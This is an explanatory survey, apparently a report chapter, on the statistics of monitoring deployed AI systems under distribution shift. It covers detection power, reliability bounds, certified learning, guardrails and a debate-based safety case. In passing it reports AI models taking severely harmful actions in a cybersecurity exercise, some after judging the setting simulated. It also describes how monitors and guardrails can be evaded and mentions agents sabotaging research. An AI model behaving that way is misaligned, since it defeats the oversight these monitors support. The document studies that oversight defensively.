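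Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope, but the company has since added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic describes building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment as an open research problem. Checking the network isolation would have been much easier, since a single attempt to reach an outside address before each exercise could have revealed the fault. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation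 had worked as intended.

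## What the absence of an alarm shows

The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the monitor would probably have raised one after a harmful change. The chance of an alarm after a particular change is the monitor's detection power, which is separate from its false-alarm rate. Most of the guarantees described so far, including the one Zhou and colleagues prove for streams of text, limit only false alarms. A program that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random in 5% of months would meet a 5% limit on false alarms.

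*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that monitors of medical AI should control both false alarms (type I errors) and missed changes (type II errors). An operator can limit false alarms without knowing what will change. But the probability of detecting a change depends on what changes, the size of the change and the number of observations, so the operator has to specify all three to calculate it.

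### What limits detection power

The probability that a detector raises an alarm after a change can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the data it reads before and after the change. For a monitor that reads only inputs, this distance is zero under a pure conditional shift, such as the bank's new overdraft fee, so an alarm is no more likely after the shift than before it. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves the corresponding limit for models that rank stocks, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms it in tests.

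The limit is also low for rare events. If conversations are independent, the distance between two streams is at most the number of conversations times the distance for one conversation. If a change affects one conversation in a million, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most a 6% chance of having detected it after 10,000 conversations.

Larger changes are easier to detect, but a poorly designed monitor can still miss them. In simulations for *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a monitor with a fixed baseline detected a shift of size 0.3 within three turns in 45% of streams, and a shift of size 0.5 in nearly all. A second monitor detected neither shift, because its set-up phase prevented any alarm before turn 40 and the shift came at turn 31. On recorded sessions, with false alarms limited to 5%, the best configuration detected only 6.7% of changes.

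The speed of a shift, as well as its size, affects whether it is detected. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, conformal test martingales consistently detected only sharp shifts. They had much less power against slow drift, and they behaved similarly whether that drift was harmless or harmful.

### How much a month without an alarm should reassure

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that a harmful shift has occurred this month, and its monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 such months, 200 would contain a harmful shift and 800 would not. The monitor would stay silent in 760 of the 800 unchanged months. The number of changed months in which it also stays silent depends on its detection power:

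| Detection power | Silent months with a harmful shift | Silent months without one | Chance of a harmful shift, given no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 760 | 20% |
| 11.3% | 177 | 760 | 18.9% |
| 50% | 100 | 760 | 11.6% |
| 90% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

The second row uses the detection rate that Priye and colleagues measured for a small conditional shift. At that rate, a month without an alarm should barely change the bank's opinion, whereas at a 90% detection rate it would be strong evidence that no shift had occurred. Reducing false alarms would add little. With 90% detection and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the last figure would fall only from 2.6% to 2.5%. In practice it might rise, because a stricter alarm threshold usually lowers the detection rate too.

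A single figure for detection power also does not show how power varies between types of shift. Suppose that the monitor detects 90% of shifts of one type, which make up half of the 200 harmful shifts. The other half, such as a change in the bank's fees, do not affect the data it reads. The monitor then raises no alarm in 10 months with a shift of the first type and 95 with a shift of the second. Without an alarm, the chance of a harmful shift falls from 20% to about 12%, and nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from shifts that the monitor cannot detect. Another month without an alarm would barely reduce that part of the risk.

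The bank can estimate detection power by introducing known changes into test streams. If the monitor catches the change in all of 29 independent trials, the bank can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of such changes. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 trials, again with no misses. These results apply only to the kinds of change tested. The bank still has to judge how likely other kinds are, and its 20% figure was also a judgement.

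### From a small shift to a small rise in failures

Detection power alone does not give a failure bound. For that, the operator needs to know how much harm an undetected shift could do. The most general answer again uses total variation distance. Because a failure is an event, its probability can rise by at most ε if the distributions of conversations and their outcomes are at most ε apart:

failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate in calibration + ε.

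This holds for input shift, conditional shift and self-caused shift. If the distance ε is 0.02, a bound of 10% on the failure rate becomes 12%, which many operators could accept. A bound of one in a million becomes slightly more than 2%, about 20,000 times higher. The distance limits only how much probability moves, so the whole 2% could move to failures.

Barber and colleagues' bound on coverage follows the same logic, but for independent data it allows a loss of up to 2ε, because the proof swaps the new example with a calibration example, which changes the data in two places. This looser bound also holds when the calibration examples come from different distributions. If they all come from one distribution and only the new example comes from another, coverage falls by at most ε.

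One of their examples shows why even a justified alarm is a poor measure of lost coverage. In it, the chance of a "yes" alternates between 51% and 49% from one customer to the next. Coverage can fall by at most four percentage points, however long the stream. Yet in a long enough stream, a suitable test is almost certain to detect the alternation and reject exchangeability.

Barber and colleagues point out that an additive loss can be a serious problem when the target error rate is very low, and they give a multiplicative bound for one model of contaminated data. A multiplicative bound suits rare failures much better, because if no event became more than 1.5 times as likely, a failure rate of one in a million could rise only to 1.5 in a million. But the operator would need evidence that this limit holds for the failures themselves, which are too rare in ordinary traffic to provide that evidence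 quickly.

### The cost of showing that a shift is small

To use the additive bound, the operator has to establish that ε is small. Suppose the bank sorts conversations into d categories and wants to know whether the shares match a known reference or are at least ε away from it in total variation distance. Liam Paninski proved in 2008, for equally common categories, that the number of samples needed is of the order of

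√d / ε².

The square root comes from counting coincidences, which are pairs of samples that fall into the same category. With d equally common categories, coincidences start to appear after about √d draws, just as shared birthdays appear in surprisingly small groups. If some categories become more common than others, there are more coincidences than expected.

With 10,000 categories and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 100/0.0004, or 250,000 conversations, before a constant factor that depends on the error rates allowed. A large service could collect these in hours. But ε has to be one in a million to ensure that a failure rate of one in a million no more than doubles. The formula then gives 10¹⁴ conversations, which a service with a million conversations a day would take about 270,000 years to collect.

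Even the test that needs fewer samples solves an easier problem than the bank's. It distinguishes an exact match from a distance of at least ε, but real traffic never matches exactly. Gregory and Paul Valiant showed in 2011 that a test accepting small differences and rejecting larger ones needs a number of samples that grows as d/log d, which is almost proportional to d. For 10,000 categories, d/log d is about 1,100 and the square root of d is 100, before allowing for ε.

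Sorting conversations into categories also discards information. Two sets of conversations can have the same share in every category and still differ within categories, so the distance between the shares can only understate the distance between the conversations.

Distance measurements are also noisy. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) tracks the errors of several language models that answer questions as a council, and compares them between two windows of graded answers. Two windows in which no model's behaviour changed were 0.033 apart. When one member changed its behaviour for a tenth of the window, the distance was 0.036, too close to 0.033 to show that anything had changed. When it did so for a fifth of the window, the distance was 0.074. An operator who used 0.033 in the additive bound would have to raise a 10% failure bound to 13.3% even though nothing had changed.

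The bank only needs to know how often failures occur under the new distribution, though, because its bound concerns that one event. Counting failures takes much less data than comparing whole distributions.

### How many failures come before an alarm

Suppose the failure rate rises from p to q, and an e-process bets on this change. The bet that makes wealth grow fastest multiplies it by q/p after a failure and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a success. After the change, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

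D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

per conversation. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from one distribution provide evidence against another. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, an alarm threshold of A ensures an average run length of at least A. The logarithm of the wealth has to climb to about ln A before the alarm, so

detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D.

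Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for long run lengths, no detector has a substantially shorter worst-case delay.

For rare failures, D is close to q ln(q/p) − (q − p). Multiplying the delay by q gives the expected number of failures before the alarm. With r for the ratio q/p, this is

failures before the alarm ≈ ln(average run length) / (ln r − 1 + 1/r).

The rates themselves have dropped out, leaving only their ratio. For example, suppose failures rise tenfold from one in a million, and the operator accepts one false alarm per billion graded conversations. The logarithm of a billion is 20.7, and the denominator is 2.30 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.40. About 15 failures therefore occur before the alarm. The same calculation for other rises, and for a starting rate of one in a thousand, gives:

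| Rise in failure rate | Delay, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 | Delay, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 54 million conversations | 54,000 conversations | 107 |
| Tenfold | 1.5 million conversations | 1,500 conversations | 15 |
| Hundredfold | 57,000 conversations | 57 conversations | 6 |

Having about 15 failures before an alarm is acceptable if each is a rude reply, but not if each is a fatal drug dose. Tolerating more false alarms helps only a little. With one false alarm per million conversations, a tenfold rise in the failure rate would still cause about ten failures before the alarm.

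These counts are optimistic because they assume that the operator grades every conversation without error and knows in advance how far the rate will rise. If the bank grades a random 1% of conversations, the alarm still needs about 15 graded failures, but about 1,500 will have occurred in total. False flags can delay the alarm even more. If the grader catches every failure but also flags one acceptable reply in 1,000, a tenfold rise from one failure in a million increases the flags only from about 1,001 to 1,010 per million conversations, and roughly 5,000 real failures occur before the alarm. People could bring that number back down to about 15 by checking every flagged reply, but they would have to check about 1,500 replies in the 1.5 million conversations before the alarm.

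An operator can also use the formula to decide which questions to monitor. Hu and Su also simulated an attacker who applies peer pressure only on the 10% of questions where the model is least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. With an alarm threshold of 20, a monitor of overall coverage would need about 350 graded questions to detect the attack. A monitor of only the least confident tenth would need about five graded questions from that group, which arrive within about 50 questions overall. But the operator has to choose the group before the attack, and an attacker who knows the choice can target other questions.

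### Ultra-high reliability

Verifying very low failure rates was difficult long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical aircraft systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

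Their main result concerns a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To expect a median of 10⁹ hours until the first failure, the observer needs 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. The rule of three leads to a test of similar length. Less testing is enough only if the observer starts with a strong belief that the program is reliable. In one example, an observer who wants to conclude that the median is a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must essentially have believed that before the test.

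A popular AI model accumulates operating experience much faster than an aircraft. A service with a million conversations a day needs only three days to support a bound of one in a million on the failure rate, if graders find no failures in those conversations. But this evidence arrives after release, the grading would be expensive, and the bound applies only to those three days. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that simulated deployment has a similar limit for rare catastrophic failures.

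Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could fill the gap. A developer's record provides only limited support. If its previous ten products all met the target and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one does is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that it misses the target. This estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, but software has no accepted measure of similarity. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but they conclude that the improvement is not dramatic.

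Several independently written versions of a program can be run together so that one can correct another. Experiments showed that this improves reliability much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because an input that makes one version fail is often difficult for the others too. The same reasoning applies to monitors. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful changes would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. If both read the same misleading transcript, they could together miss close to 10%.

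### Adding prior evidence to a clean record

Later researchers accepted this arithmetic but tried to make better use of prior evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) did this for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Bayesian statistics normally requires a prior distribution that gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and an arbitrary choice of prior can make the result too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues require only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal, and calculate the result under the least favourable prior distribution that fits this belief.

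For a car with no fatal accidents in n miles, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on the engineering goal g and the rest on the rate p that the company wants to rule out. The probability that the car is safer than p is then at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe takes 275 million fatality-free miles by the classical method. If a company starts with 90% confidence that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If its initial confidence is only 10%, it needs 476 million, more than the classical method requires. No amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer, because the company has stated no belief about rates that low.

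The method also covers a change of conditions. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, and the company wants to make the same claim for a second. If the company is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million clean miles in the second city, and if it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. A much longer clean record in the first city can eventually weaken the claim for the second, because it suggests that the first city is exceptionally safe and so gives more weight to the possibility that the second is not.

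With this formula, the company can calculate how many fewer miles it needs when a monitor raises no alarm. The bank's 20% chance of a harmful shift corresponds to 80% confidence that conditions are no worse. If a monitor with 11.3% detection power raises no alarm, that confidence rises to 81.1% and the required mileage falls by about 3%. If the monitor has 90% detection power, the confidence rises to 97.4%. A monitor that powerful can replace a good deal of new testing, but the company still needs about 43 million miles.

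Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying 90% confidence before the test with a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This might be a mechanism that brings a car to a safe stop, or a sandbox without network access for a coding agent. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, describes the problem of justifying strong enough beliefs as unsolved. Confidence in a safeguard can also be wrong, as when Anthropic's partner ran cybersecurity exercises with an open internet connection that everyone believed was closed.

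### Monitoring near misses instead

Instead of waiting for catastrophes, an operator could count near misses, which usually come first and are far more common. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a near miss and 1% of near misses lead to serious harm, so one conversation in a million causes serious harm. If near misses become ten times as common, a monitor that counts them raises an alarm after about 15 near misses, or about 15,000 conversations. The expected number of serious harms in that time is 0.15, compared with 15 for a monitor that counts only serious harms.

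The calculation depends on the following relationship:

rate of harm = (rate of near misses × chance that a near miss leads to harm) + rate of harm without a near miss.

The monitor measures only the rate of near misses. If that rate is steady but the chance that a near miss leads to serious harm rises from 1% to 10%, serious harm becomes ten times as common and the monitor detects nothing. It also misses any new kind of harm that occurs without near misses. The operator therefore needs evidence about how often near misses lead to serious harm, what share of serious harm follows near misses, and whether both figures stay the same when the model or its uses change.

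That evidence is hard to collect. To show that a near miss has at most a 1% chance of leading to harm, the operator needs about 300 near misses, none of which led to harm. An operator who intervenes in every near miss never finds out what would have happened without the intervention. In many engineering fields, a theory connects small problems to large ones, so an engineer can overload a part and learn how it will behave under normal stress. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress becomes too high.

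Self-driving car companies, for example, report disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car. Some researchers have used the falling rate of disengagements to track progress, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it is a poor measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, and they miss some dangers that happen to cause no accident. As the car improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so a falling rate can partly reflect worse supervision. Rewarding companies for a low rate would encourage them to reduce disengagements whether or not this makes the cars safer. A long downward trend also does not show that the latest software update was an improvement.

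Near misses are still useful for finding faults, and for some systems their link to harm can be measured. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tries to predict when an AI agent will violate a safety rule, using a Markov model that estimates what will happen next from the agent's current state. This monitor flagged 94.7% of the trajectories that ended in a violation and 11.8% of the safe ones, with an average warning of 3.7 steps. A language model acting as judge flagged 52.6% of the violations and 38.2% of the safe trajectories. The test was small, and the Markov monitor's 95% confidence intervals are 83–99% for detection and 5–27% for false alarms.

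If one task in 1,000 leads to a violation, these rates imply that a task without an alarm has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of leading to a violation. That is a substantial reduction, although more than 99% of the alarms would be false. The reduction applies to agents that approach violations in the same ways as the agents in the test. If an agent reaches a violation by a new route, the operator has no measured detection rate and so cannot calculate how much the absence of an alarm reduces the risk.

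## Guarantees that do not rest on a stable distribution

A guarantee can still hold when the data change if something other than the distribution stays fixed. Conformal prediction for known joint distributions works this way, because the operator knows how the system chooses its inputs. Online conformal methods need no fixed distribution, but they guarantee only a long-run average, not safety at each step. Stronger guarantees require other assumptions, such as a fixed rule that links inputs to correct answers or a person the system can always ask.

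### Detecting shift to certify accuracy

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that shift detection can certify accuracy without new labels. Their learner is an algorithm that receives labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from deployment. It either rejects the deployment data or accepts them and returns a prediction rule. In the simplest version, it must have two properties, each with high probability:

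- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of deployment inputs.
- **Completeness:** if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Most change detectors guarantee only something like completeness, which limits false alarms. Soundness makes acceptance informative, because it limits errors.

Suppose the bank sends every transfer above a certain limit to a member of staff, and a learner must infer the limit from past transfers. The largest transfer that went straight through was £900, and the smallest that staff checked was £1,000. These two transfers determine the right answer for every amount outside the range between them. If at most 1% of next month's transfers fall in that range, the learner can accept, with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, however much the other amounts have changed. If 30%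 fall in the range, it rejects.

In principle, a learner of this kind could also certify the bank's chatbot. It would train on graded conversations and predict which live ones will fail. If it accepted the live traffic with ε at 1%, its predicted failure rate would be within one percentage point of the true rate. The bank would then have a current bound on the failure rate without grading any new conversations.

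The proof avoids the problem of two worlds with identical inputs by assuming that one rule gives the right answers in both settings. Suppose the bank lowers the true limit from £950 to £500 on 1 July, which breaks this assumption. The amounts customers transfer stay the same, so the learner accepts, and its rule is now wrong about every transfer between £500 and £950.

The general version of the theorem covers such cases with a term λ, the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in the permitted class can achieve. If a fifth of transfers lie between the new limit and the old one, every possible limit gets some of them wrong before or after the change, and λ is 20%. The guarantee then allows an error of ε plus a constant multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a term of this kind. The theorem still holds in July, but the bank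 doesn't know that λ has risen from zero to 20%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that estimating λ generally requires labels from deployment.

Stavropoulos also tightens the guarantee. The standard version limits the error to λ plus the best achievable training error plus ε. If nothing has changed and the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, λ is 10% and the standard guarantee allows an error of 15% plus ε. The new version drops the training error term, which leaves 10% plus ε. The learner can check the new condition without deployment labels, but the guarantee still contains λ.

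### What the learner has to know in advance

The learner needs a class of rules that contains a good one, and usually a training distribution of a known shape. One of the main methods from Klivans and colleagues takes the averages of the input features, and of products of several features, and compares them between training and deployment. It rejects if any average differs too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data. This works for classes of rules that polynomials can approximate closely from above and below, such as small decision trees and halfspaces. A halfspace answers yes when a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold.

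The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. A small text embedding has 768 features, which gives about 15 billion products of up to four features. If no halfspace fits the data perfectly, the method's running time grows roughly as d^(1/ε²), where d is the number of features. For 768 features and an ε of 10%, that is about 10²⁸⁸ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Certifying a rule can also be far harder than learning it. Klivans and colleagues show this for monotone rules, in which switching a feature on never changes the answer from yes to no. With d features, learning such a rule without a shift takes on the order of 2^√d steps, but certifying it under a shift takes at least on the order of 2^d. For 100 features, ignoring constants, learning takes about a thousand steps and certifying takes at least about 10³⁰.

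These guarantees assume that the training data has a known distribution, usually a bell curve or a uniform one, and there is no reason to expect either from embeddings of conversations. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that efficient learners need some such assumption even for halfspaces, unless someone solves a long-standing open problem in learning theory. They also prove that a learner can handle halfspaces efficiently under any training distribution if it can request labels for inputs of its own choosing before it sees the deployment data. A chatbot's developer could provide such labels by writing prompts and grading the replies. But the result would apply only if a halfspace separated the conversations that fail from those that succeed.

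In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extend the framework to neural networks that predict numbers. They assume nothing about the deployment inputs, but they limit how extreme the labels can be and how often the training inputs take extreme values. The running time is polynomial for a network with one hidden layer of a standard type and training inputs within a fixed range. For deeper networks with more general units, each extra layer doubles an exponent in the bound on the running time, and large language models have dozens of layers.

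Even a much faster algorithm would not certify a finished language model, because the guarantee applies only to the rule that the algorithm itself fits, a kind of polynomial. The bank could use the algorithm only to train a second model that predicts the chatbot's failures, and would have to know that a small network can predict them well.

Completeness also guarantees little for real traffic, because it doesn't require a learner to accept unless the two input distributions match exactly. A learner could reject every day's conversations and still satisfy the definition, much as the monitors in Han and Qu's tests raised an alarm in every run. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives algorithms for a tolerant version of the definition, which also requires learners to accept small shifts.

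### Declining individual inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets a classifier decline individual inputs, which avoids the waste of rejecting a whole day's traffic because some of it is unfamiliar. In the transfer example, the classifier would decide every case except those between £900 and £1,000. The deployment inputs can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary who knows the classifier.

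Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier in the ordinary way, then receives a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs. It searches for a second rule that agrees with the classifier on the training data but often disagrees with it on the new batch. It declines to answer wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule remains. The batch matters because an adversary can find one input that the classifier misclassifies and send slight variations of it thousands of times. Each variation looks normal by itself, but together they form a suspicious cluster. In a small test on handwritten letters, a related algorithm stayed accurate by declining mostly the repeated errors or, when trained only on lower-case letters, mostly the capitals.

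Under the guarantee, the share of deployment inputs that the classifier answers wrongly plus the share of training-like inputs that it declines is at most ε. The guarantee cannot set a fixed limit on the share of deployment inputs that the classifier declines, since all of them may be unlike the training data. That share is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions. For the test suites that GPT-5.2 could distinguish from live traffic, the distance was at least 0.93, so a system calibrated on them could decline at least 93% of live conversations without violating the guarantee.

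Two further problems arise for a large model. The first is that the achievable ε shrinks only as √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d is now the VC dimension. This dimension measures how many different patterns of answers a class of rules can fit, and for neural networks it grows with the number of parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm does better in general. If the VC dimension is a billion and the bank wants an ε of 1%, it needs about 10¹³ labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. A service with a million conversations a day would take about 27,000 years to collect 10¹³ examples. The second problem is that even the best rule may make errors. If it is wrong on 1% of inputs in both settings, errors and refusals together cannot in general fall below the order of the square root of 1%, which is 10%.

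Rejectron also assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same, so it would keep quoting the old overdraft fee. Its refusals may fall mainly on certain groups, such as customers who write in a language rare in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where uneven refusals would do harm.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that, without assumptions on the distributions, declining single inputs and rejecting a whole batch are equally hard up to a polynomial factor. A learner that rejects a batch has found some difference between the training inputs and the new ones. Their algorithm applies this learner repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions. It answers in regions where the learner accepts and declines in regions that contain almost only new inputs. The bank would therefore save at most a polynomial factor in computing time by shutting down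 the whole chatbot instead of declining unusual questions.

### Asking a person for help

Declining an input is safe only if doing nothing causes no harm. A self-driving car cannot simply decline to drive round a bend, but a person might take over. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, in each round, either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable error, and the product of these probabilities over all rounds is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe.

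Ordinary online learning requires only that the average loss per round approach zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rarer. Plaut and colleagues require the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds to approach the mentor's as the number of rounds grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help must also approach zero.

In general, no agent can do both. Suppose situations lie along a line divided into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. If there are far more sections than questions the agent asks, it has to guess in most of them. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

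Success becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class, and if knowledge transfers between similar situations. The second condition means that following the mentor's advice for situation x′ in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which occasionally asks the mentor at random. The agent also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The learning algorithm makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how much each one can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

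Situations may change over time and may even depend on the agent's earlier actions, so the method copes with self-caused shift. The price depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Over T rounds, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

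| Features | Share of rounds with a question | Factor on the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.93 |
| 768 | 99.6% | 0.99 |

The agent soon works largely by itself when there is one feature, but with the 768 features of a small text embedding, the mentor would have to answer nearly every question. Even then, the bound on the extra risk would rule out almost nothing.

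Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the share of questions for ten features from 72% to about 53%. They also extend the result to environments where one action can permanently cut the agent off from good outcomes, and where the agent must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. They acknowledge that the bounds remain barely useful with many features, and suggest that existing data could replace many of the questions. The method also needs exact distances between situations, a requirement they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

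For language, the main obstacle is measuring distance. A request to add the euro to the payments code and a request to add the Kuwaiti dinar differ by a word or two, and most embeddings would place them close together. But the dinar has three decimal places and the euro has two, so applying advice about the euro to the dinar leads to a costly error. A better measure would separate them, but to build it the developers would have to know in advance which differences matter. The mentor's policy must also stay fixed, so if the right answer changes on 1 July, the situation has to include the date or the new fee.

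Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that cannot ask for help and can only act or abstain. The agent can learn safely by acting in situations close to familiar ones, but if every situation is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

### Assuming that the truth is among the candidates

A Bayesian guarantee replaces the stable distribution with a list of theories about the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), each theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, so a theory can include drift, seasons or the effects of the agent's own actions. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. Before each action, it calculates the probability of harm under each theory that is still plausible, and blocks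 the action if any of these probabilities exceeds a limit.

The proof uses the same mathematics as an e-process. The ratio of the true theory's prior probability to its current probability starts at 1, and the ratio's expected value never rises. By Ville's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a twentieth of its prior value. If the system keeps every theory whose probability is above a suitable cut-off, there is at least a 95% chance that the true one is always among them. In that case, the most pessimistic theory kept gives an upper bound on the real risk.

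The cut-off, α, applies to a theory's probability divided by the combined probability of that theory and all more likely ones. The cut-off must be below 5% of the true theory's prior probability. Suppose the bank has three theories about what happens when its coding agent runs a certain clean-up command. Each has a prior probability of one third, so α must be below 1.67%, say 1.6%.

| Theory | Chance of harm | Probability now | Probability after more data |
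|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 70% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 25% | 9% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 1% |

At present all three theories pass the cut-off, and the bound on harm is 40%, although the average over the theories is about 2.6%. After more data, theory C falls below the cut-off and the bound drops to 2%. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below 5 in 100 million, and a single far-fetched theory could block a harmless action for a very long time.

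Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data from one distribution. With enough data, it holds for the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, but the proof does not establish how much data is enough.

They tested their guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions, up to 25 times in a run. Each action earned a random reward, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that killed the agent and ended the run. With a low α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. With 1,024 possible reward rules, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, which makes the guardrail very cautious.

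The limit on the risk of each action also has to be much stricter than it might seem. If every action carries a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%.

For a general-purpose model, the assumption that the truth has a positive prior probability is hard to check and even harder to satisfy. A complete theory would have to assign probabilities to what developers will request, what websites will return and what other agents will do. Bengio and colleagues list several other problems, including how to calculate the probabilities and how to correct for errors in a neural network that approximates them. An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

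Errors in the record of harm cause another difficulty. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when someone records harm make the same predictions while the records are accurate. Both therefore stay on the list, which helps if tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory. Once the records become inaccurate, however, the data favour the wrong theory, as they would if the bank's grader began to miss failures.

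A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different danger, that the predictor itself might learn to steer events through its answers. The proposed training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. Under assumptions about the training process and the rarity of dangerous predictors, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm behind its guardrail. But the paper measures harm by what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would expect from the available data, not by what actually happens. It expressly excludes honest mistakes caused by missing data, which make up most mistakes after a distribution shift.

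### Continuing to train during deployment

An operator can also accept that the distribution will change and keep correcting the model. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer could argue on this basis that an AI research agent is safe. The agent works inside an AI company and might sabotage its research, for example by producing false results. Its developers train it through debates, in which one model argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and the outcome determines the reward. The argument has four parts:

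1. Training has taught the agent to debate well.
2. An agent that debates well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third part replaces the assumption of a stable distribution. Debates assess every answer and action in deployment, and the developers retrain the agent at regular intervals with the same kind of reward as before. If the research questions change, the agent learns from the new ones. The assessments are in effect labels for every output, and the developers use them to correct the model directly rather than to trigger an alarm.

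The correction comes only after the errors, so the argument needs a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the largest possible loss from a single decision and k the number of decisions between updates. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned system, is at most of the order of ρk√T. Suppose a wrong decision costs at most £10 and the developers update the model after every 100 decisions. Leaving out the constant factor, the limit over a million decisions is £1 million, or an average of £1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the average falls to 10p. If one decision could cost £1 billion, the limit over a million decisions would average £100 million per decision, which is too high to offer any protection.

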